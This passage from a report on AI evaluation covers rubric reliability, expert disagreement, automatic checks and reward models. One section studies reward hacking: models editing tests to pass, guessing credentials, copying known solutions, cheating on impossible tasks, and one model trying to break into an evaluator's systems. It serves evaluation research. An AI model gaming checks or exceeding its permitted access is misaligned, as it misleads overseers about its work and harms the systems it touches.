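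The drop in agreement on relevance is easier to trust because it is so large. A physician can often check a single medical fact without reading the rest of the answer, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on what surrounds it. Risks are hard to rate sentence by sentence because an answer that fails to mention a side effect has no sentence to mark as wrong. Sentence ratings also took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for whole-answer ratings, although rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results.

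Breaking a judgement into parts can also lose information about the whole. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys graded work on 30 legal tasks, using rubric scores and direct comparisons between two outputs. Language models had written the outputs at three intended levels of quality. The comparisons matched the intended order substantially better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation measures how well the attorneys recovered the intended order, not how well they agreed with one another, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed grading form is better.

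### Rewriting the criteria

Even for clause 9 alone, lawyers can disagree about a criterion such as "identifies the important risks". The test's author could replace it with a checklist that requires the answer to state the limit, say that it covers data breaches, and propose an exception for them. Graders need much less judgement to apply this list. But an answer might point out that the supplier has few assets, so even a higher limit might be worthless. The checklist would give no credit for this point, though it may be the most useful advice in the answer.

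*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a language model for Japanese law, uses this kind of checklist. Given a scenario and one clause, a model must identify the client's risks, suggest points to negotiate and revise the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then grades the answer against three to six points from official commentary by a lawyer-supervised committee. The open models tested covered between 17% and 27% of the points, and Opus covered 47.5%. These scores measure how much of the committee's advice the models reproduced, so they don't distinguish bad advice from sound advice that the committee hadn't given.

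*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) proposes a rough guide for judging whether the success criteria are clear enough for a task in Terminal Bench, a test of AI agents on computer tasks. The test author imagines two experts who each read the task and separately write a program to check solutions. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one expert's check should also pass the other's.

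The question about the risks in clause 9 would fail this test, because one lawyer's check might require a warning about data breaches while the other's might require a comment on whether a court would enforce the limit. The manager could ask instead, "If we paid £80,000 in the past twelve months, what is the most the supplier would owe us under clause 9, and does that limit cover data breaches?" Both lawyers would accept "£80,000, and yes", and a program could compare an answer with theirs. But that answer doesn't settle whether the hospital should sign, which is what it wanted to know.

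A task that passes the two-expert test may still be wrong or not worthwhile. Bercovich warns that an instruction can be well specified but wrong, especially when an AI wrote a page of requirements that nobody checked. Bercovich also tells contributors to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. That rule is sensible for Terminal Bench, but it means the test is more useful for identifying tasks to exclude than for making subjective tasks checkable.

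### Clearer rubrics for model judges

Most experiments on rewriting rubrics use LLM judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two models edited rubrics and compared their scores with those of people who had used the original rubrics. Adding context and representative examples tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. The effect depended on the model. For word choice in one set of essays, adding three examples and scoring each criterion separately raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.45 to 0.55. The same changes left Llama 3.1's correlation at 0.51, down from 0.55 with separate scoring alone. Since the people never saw the edited rubrics, the experiment didn't test whether clearer wording would have helped them agree with one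 another.

A judge's answers may be stable and still depend on how the task is worded. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using twelve versions of the task. Median agreement was 0.91 within a version and 0.76 between versions. A team that used only one version could not have measured the lower agreement between versions.

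In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether disagreement between judges could show which parts of a rubric need repair. Five LLM judges from three companies first graded a small sample. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, the editor made the same kind of changes to an equal number of other clauses. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before the evaluation and tested the rubrics on three datasets. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

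| Dataset | Change in judges' agreement with one another (alpha) | Change in judges' agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical answers | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the gain on news summaries met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance, which was an increase of at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero. On those summaries, targeting the disputed clauses raised agreement among judges by 0.074 more than the control edits did, but the judges did not agree more with the human experts. The apparent fall on medical answers was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

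This is probably because an editor who sees only the judges' disagreements can't know what the human raters meant. Suppose the judges disagree about "important risks" in the hospital's contract, and the editor defines them as the risks that could cost the most money. The judges will probably agree more with each other, but they may agree less with a lawyer who cares most about patient privacy. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the control edits than after the targeted ones, although each interval included zero. The study's weaknesses include its use of Claude models as the editor and three of the five judges. It also didn't test whether the rubrics were equivalent, so a small effect on agreement with people remains possible.

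Han and Kim had also planned to replace rubric clauses with automatic checks where they could. The editor model matched none of their 75 sub-criteria to the four available programs, which checked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting faults and words shared with the source. This suggests that the rubrics mostly concerned qualities that simple text checks miss, though other programs might be able to check some of the 75. Han and Kim say their results don't show what effect replacing clauses with automatic checks would have.

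### Who writes the criteria

Language models can both write and apply criteria, which matters to developers who use rubrics as training rewards. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written criteria on 1,147 pairs of responses. The human annotators wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, before seeing either response. Model judges then chose the better response using no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or the human rubric.

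| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across the seven judges tested, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the judges' own. Zhang and colleagues tried more computation on two models, but it didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32. The methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human lists.

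In two cases, the model wrote checkable criteria for the wrong task. One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into a query for the MongoDB database system. The human rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic and define what the code would support. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and full coverage, so its judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what savings of 120,000 would become after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, whereas the model's rubric rewarded a calculation that assumed 3%.

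The gap may be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning contained hidden errors. Two annotators worked independently on each human rubric, and a senior reviewer removed subjective criteria and any without consensus, which explains some of the rubrics' clarity. The models used as judges and rubric writers are older than the current leading models, which may write better criteria.

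Model judges disagree more on some kinds of criteria than on others. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria to research reports by three AI systems. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of the 2,793 verdicts. The rate was 27.9% for criteria requiring critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, and 14.8% for criteria requiring a list of items.

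Criteria about quantities had the highest disagreement rate, 36.7%, which is surprising because numbers seem easy to check. That figure covers only 30 verdicts on ten criteria, so it may well be due to chance. A keyword search sorted the criteria, so the categories are rough and can overlap. Gemini was also the more lenient judge in 75% of disagreements, so much of the disagreement may concern how strictly to grade rather than what the criteria mean. Rao and Callison-Burch say these figures don't establish that rewriting the criteria would help.

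### Discarding hard cases

Suppose a test's author collects many questions about contracts and drops the ones lawyers disagree on, such as whether a court would enforce a limit on liability after gross negligence. The remaining questions make a more reliable test, but a hospital would probably most want a lawyer's help with the dropped ones.

Different groups of raters tend to find the same cases difficult, so dropping those cases removes a particular kind of case and not just random errors. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labelled ten texts on which language models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The probability that two workers' labels differed was 14 percentage points higher for the second set of texts.

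Test designers can keep hard cases if experts spend more time on them. For *ACORD* (2025), a dataset of contract clauses, a student and two attorneys rated each clause independently, and a panel of three to six lawyers settled disagreements, so the disputed clauses stayed in the data. However, the revised scores can hide how much the first raters disagreed.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton describe in unusual detail how discussion and filtering change agreement. They wanted to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four researchers judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

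Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined that researcher's discussion. They left out ties, so guessing would give 50% agreement. The table shows how often the preferences matched, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
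|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Any | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%. Agreement rose, from 59% to 68%, only in the comparisons where a researcher felt strongly, which were fewer than one fifth of the total. Even that rise could easily be chance. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error on the nine-point difference would be about 16 points either way, and the true margin is probably larger because the same people and proposals recur.

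Baig and colleagues argue that discussion added information, because averaging two partners' earlier scores gave only 57% agreement. They also report that agreement rose for all seven researchers who still had strong preferences after discussion. However, one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons in that analysis, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six supplied between two and eight comparisons each. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions others would share, without bringing the group closer together. That recognition would still be useful to someone building a test.

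The next filter kept only pairs whose two proposals a researcher had scored at least two points apart. For proposals on the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions, where the same filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs. Held-out researchers agreed with the preferred answers 77% of the time on the 85 pairs that allowed a comparison.

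That figure depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues kept. When they chose the pairs to remove at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. It was about 70% on the 52 pairs that contained none of the four most common proposals. Also, 74 of the 92 pairs compare proposals for different questions, and often no single held-out researcher had judged both proposals, so the estimate for those pairs may combine scores from two people. They think this slightly understates agreement, because people use the scale differently.

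A test that needs dependable answers can reasonably use only clear cases, since unfiltered cases can give uninformative results. In an earlier comparison of proposals by humans and by an AI system, each side won about half the time, but the raters also agreed only about half the time, so nobody could tell whether the proposals were equally good or the ratings were mostly noise. The 77% agreement rate applies only to pairs that passed the filters, not to research proposals in general. Without filtering, agreement among safety researchers was close to chance.

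Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. Misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about the question and unfamiliarity with earlier work accounted for 37%. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or different views of what makes research valuable. Clearer proposals or better information might help with the first group but probably not with the second.

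### How models scored on the filtered pairs

Baig and colleagues asked nineteen models which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. The newest model tested dates from July 2026, so the results don't cover the current leading models.

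A score of 60% on 92 pairs is weak evidence of skill, because the best of nineteen models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, which is some further evidence of skill. The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 8.

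The models' mistakes also show that extra context can hurt performance. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to judge the proposals on their own merits, not on how well they answered the research question. But the models often favoured the proposal that answered the question better. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few pairs, but the improvement suggests that the models had treated answering the question as a success criterion when the researchers had not.

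## Scoring and training against automatic checks

Once a success criterion is precise enough, a program can apply it to thousands of outputs with little effort. Developers use automatic checks to score and train models, so a gap in a check can distort a model's behaviour as well as its score.

### How a check reaches its verdict

A test suite runs code and compares the results with expected ones. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. One test runs the function on [3, 1, 2], where the expected result is 2, and another runs it on [1, 2, 3, 4], where the expected result is 2.5. The function passes if both results match, even if it would crash on an empty list, because neither test uses one.

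SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, automatically checks solutions to real problems from open-source software. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). As Epoch AI explains, a program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already passed and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. A successful patch passes every test in both sets.

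Grading with an answer key means comparing a final answer with a stored one. This is simple for a whole number but harder for a formula, because people can write the same formula in many ways. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope where a model answered P/(3√6) and the key had (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

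In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking for numerical answers. Their test has 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One is to work out how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The researchers gave values for the axion's mass and speed, the solid's refractive index and so on, and asked for two numbers that would be hard to guess. They considered using an LLM judge to compare formulas but decided it would add errors of its own.

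A proof checker such as Lean can judge a proof without an answer key, so it works even on theorems nobody has proved before. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language, and the proof is a series of steps in the same language. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms and the rules of logic.

### Training on the verdict

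Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these verdicts to change the model. The developer has the model attempt a checkable task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The check gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and repeats the process over many tasks.

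In one common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group. If attempt i gets reward r_i and the average reward in the group is r̄, its advantage is

A_i = r_i − r̄

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight. With a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. Training therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do some of the time. This also supports Wei's condition that a checker should be able to rank solutions, since a graded score could still distinguish the best of eight failures from the worst.

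An automatic check gives one result for the whole attempt. If the model makes a mistake halfway through and still reaches the right answer, training on that result makes the mistake more likely too.

### The verifier's law

Wei's main claim, which he calls the "verifier's law", is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Neither quantity in the law has a unit, so "proportional" is best read loosely. Wei's reasoning is that a fast, accurate check allows many training updates, each carrying a lot of information.

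His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. If so, the popular ones can't show how fast models improve at tasks that are hard to verify. He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions to a single problem and keeps improving the ones that score best. It works on problems where a program can score any candidate, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a given size.

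Mathematical results from 2026 are much stronger evidence. Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents have solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carried a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI released a formal proof that solutions can blow up in finite time. Another concerns percolation, the study of grids in which each link is open with the same probability. Above a critical probability, the open links form an infinite cluster, and mathematicians had long conjectured that no such cluster exists at the critical probability itself. There is now a Lean proof of this for every dimension from two upwards. The law predicts such successes, but they don't show how much of the models' ability came from training against proof checkers.

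The best agent solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, but Chandra and colleagues say that agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and chosen a question. In their experience, agents are bad at judging which problems are worth working on and at switching to an easier problem that is just as interesting. They can't quantify this, and they accept that other physicists may have had different experiences.

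A more indirect sign is the rise in mathematics listings on the preprint server arXiv, which were 33.5% higher in January–August 2026 than a year earlier. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, estimate that this was 11.9% more than a weighted mix of other subjects would predict. Mathematics had the largest break from its predicted path among the fifteen subjects they could compare, which would happen by chance one time in fifteen. They suggest that the ease of checking AI's mathematical work is part of the reason for the rise, but the number of papers doesn't measure whether they are correct.

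The evidence is against a strong reading of the law, in which models improve at tasks with automatic checks and stall at the rest. In GDPval, experts rated nearly half of the best model's work in 2025 as at least equal to a professional's. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared models' progress on automatic tests with their progress as judged by people on the same tasks. Maintainers, who decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, a project accepts, judged patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches' acceptance rate rose over that period, but by about 9.6 percentage points a year less than their pass rate on the tests.

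That difference has a standard error of 5.5 points. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. Progress on the human standard may therefore have been slower, but it didn't stop. Some of that progress may have come from training on checks, since a model that learns to write working code will probably also write code that maintainers like better. Wei himself forecasts a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, which leaves room for progress on other tasks.

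### Accepting bad work

Work can pass tests even when its intended users would reject it. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue and had written tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues and judged that none of the attempts could be merged without changes.

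The contrast between 38% and zero makes the tests look worse than the evidence warrants. Only four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, and none out of four is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about one half. The kinds of problem METR found are more informative than this contrast.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
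| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Faults in formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Attempts that passed the tests had a much lower rate of faults in the core function, which the tests covered, but other problems were about as common. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing attempt, so the agent had done a good part of the work. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and smaller projects might have accepted more of the attempts.

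The 2026 study is larger, and its reviewers were actual maintainers. Four of them reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34% would therefore score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

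Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Their reasons ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap could be quite different for 2026 models.

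Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so they rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, although they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready on average. Whether to merge a patch is partly subjective, and a model could meet one maintainer's standard but fall short of another's.

### Rejecting good work

A test can also be too strict. If a test for the median function requires the error message "list is empty", it will reject a function that reports "no values given" instead, although the programmer never specified the wording.

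This fault was very common in the original SWE-bench. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the 540 or so that remained. The screening seems to have worked fairly well against this fault. When METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues, although with so few issues the true rate could be nearly 20%. The screening was less complete against the opposite error, as 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches a year later.

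OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of tasks on which the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 to be broken, while software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details that were left out of the instructions, and others covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers reported too little coverage in 9.4% of all the tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so competent reviewers can disagree even about whether a check is adequate. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro.

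By that estimate, only about 512 tasks are sound. The 80.3% score corresponds to about 587 passes, so at least 75 of them were on tasks that OpenAI considers broken. A model can pass such a task because the tests are lax, or because it has seen the accepted solution and reproduces details it couldn't have inferred.

Answer keys also contain errors. In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong because the experts who supplied the problems had made subtle errors in their solutions. The researchers found these errors when they consulted the experts, who then corrected them. Astra's only remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved. It asks for an equation that would produce a given curve and, by the researchers' account, involves some play on words.

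This procedure improves the key, but it can miss mistakes that an expert and the model share, because the researchers rechecked a solution when a strong model disagreed with it. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, has a written rule for disagreements. Before graders count an error against the model, they compare both its answer and the reference solution with the published question. They apply any resulting decision to all models.

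Ansari and colleagues had physicists at Yale and elsewhere audit six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public sources, the physicists examined 152 apparent errors and attributed 148 to the grader or the benchmark and four to the model. On the three with problems written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose sharply after the audit. The last column of the table shows each score multiplied by the number of questions.

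| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Approximate number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23 → 47 |

The model's score on HLE-Physics rose after the audit because the auditors removed 86 questions they judged flawed, not because it answered more questions correctly. They examined only questions on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, so flawed questions with at least one attempt marked correct stayed in. This probably makes the new score somewhat too high. The gains on the other two benchmarks are more convincing because the auditors repaired questions and solutions instead of mostly discarding them. For CritPt, they derived their own solutions without access to the official ones.

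### Checks that models write

Reviewing automatic checks by hand is slow, and most real tasks have no check. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore built Veritas, a set of instructions and tools that a language model uses to write a check for a task before anyone has attempted it. The model gets no reference solution or sample attempts.

Veritas first lists the evidence that the check will have when it runs, because an agent's own account is easy to fake. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, so if the check can compare the database before and after, it should rely on that comparison. The model can also search a library of 19,603 rules for requirements that the task leaves unstated, such as asking a customer to confirm before issuing a refund. Finally, under nine drafting principles, the model should judge outcomes and make each comparison as loose as it can be while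 still separating right from wrong. For example, a check should look at the type of an error and ignore the exact message.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the resulting verdicts agreed with those of the official checks. With the model held constant, Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. On two sets of command-line tasks not used in its design, it scored 0.47 and 0.55. Seven other tools for running the same model scored lower on all four sets of tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.73 on the customer-service tasks. Agreement with the official checks therefore depends a great deal on how a developer sets up the model.

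These figures may overstate the checks' accuracy, because many of the attempts they were tested on were artificial. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the attempts were the correct patch, an empty patch and the correct patch with a line missing. A real agent's wrong answer may be more plausible.

When the generated checks made mistakes, they mostly rejected correct solutions. This is probably less harmful for training than accepting incorrect ones, because it wastes some successful attempts but doesn't train the model to produce bad work.

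### Passing the check without doing the task

A check's verdict is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want and that a model is trained to raise. Reward hacking is raising the score without improving the quality. Rare hacks can quickly become more common during training. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task. It tries to solve the task honestly 980 times and succeeds 49 times. In the other 20 attempts, it edits the tests so that they always pass. Hacks are only 2% of all attempts but 29% of the 69 that the check accepts. Training then makes the hacks more likely along with the honest solutions.

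Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some training tasks in which the model operated a computer inadvertently rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in computer tasks outside the training. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future runs. It also reports that the model successfully cheats in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

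*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. Keeping some tests hidden added very little to the detection of cheating, while an LLM judge that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. Zhang, Bai and colleagues mention a more drastic exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the official programs ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify and then relied on the output.

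Agents can also look up the answer. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the maintainers' own solution on the internet, and METR excluded those runs. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) cites the software company Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

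Cheating rates now vary widely between models. The security start-up Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures several risks, including how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the following results.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
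| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, isn't negligible. Gray Swan argues, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents have chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheated at that rate, independently each time, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. But the rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan built to measure cheating, and ordinary work may offer fewer or less tempting shortcuts.

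Impossible tasks make cheating especially easy to measure, because any pass must be a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from earlier in 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of impossible coding problems, and on 37.5% when instructed not to. The rates for Claude Mythos Preview were 37.5% and 20.0%, so the instruction helped but was far from sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Each company ran its own test, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

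AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend between capability and cheating in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, although every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. AISI suggests that how developers train a model affects cheating more than capability does, which would fit the wide spread in Gray Swan's results.

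Cheating can also make a score hard to interpret. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its software tasks, and METR concluded that the results were not a robust measure of what the model could do.

### What a pass guarantees

Passing a working check without cheating guarantees only that the output has the property the check tests. This is true even of proof checkers. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "some" instead of "every" in the formal statement. The checker will correctly accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof. A person has to read the statement to notice the mistake.

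For software, the missing property may matter a great deal to users. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) tested that model on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws. Its code passed the functional checks on 59.8% of the tasks and the security checks on 19.0%. So on at least 40.8% of the tasks, the code worked but was not secure, and a developer who ran only the functional tests would have accepted it. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, sells security software and has an interest in such findings, but the 40.8% minimum follows directly from the two pass rates.

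A developer can add a security check once someone has thought of it. Other requirements give a program nothing to examine, such as whether a colleague will find the code easy to maintain next year. When the available evidence can't settle a requirement, Veritas sensibly makes the model declare it unchecked and forbids it to invent a substitute test. Readers of the verdict then know what they still have to judge for themselves.

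## Training a model when quality is a matter of judgement

No program can check whether a worried patient will find medical advice clear and reassuring. To train a model on tasks like this, developers have to turn people's judgement into a score that a computer can calculate many thousands of times. They can train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, or give an LLM judge a rubric and use its grade. Either score is a proxy reward, so the model also learns from any errors in the score.

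### Learning a score from choices

A preference model, also known as a reward model, reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. Its training data are choices: people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

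P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the preference model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training the preference model adjusts its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as with automatic checks. Preference models are still in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses them as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify a response.

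### When a higher score means a worse answer

A preference model makes mistakes, and training steers the language model towards any mistakes that raise the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large preference model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller preference models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small model's score. That score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

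One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the preference model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point removes the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different form but also rose and fell.

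Random errors alone would not normally produce the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal spread. Picking high scores would still raise true quality, but by only half as much as the scores suggested. A fall usually requires errors that inflate the scores of particular kinds of answer, such as long ones. Errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score has no effect, because the answers stay in the same order.

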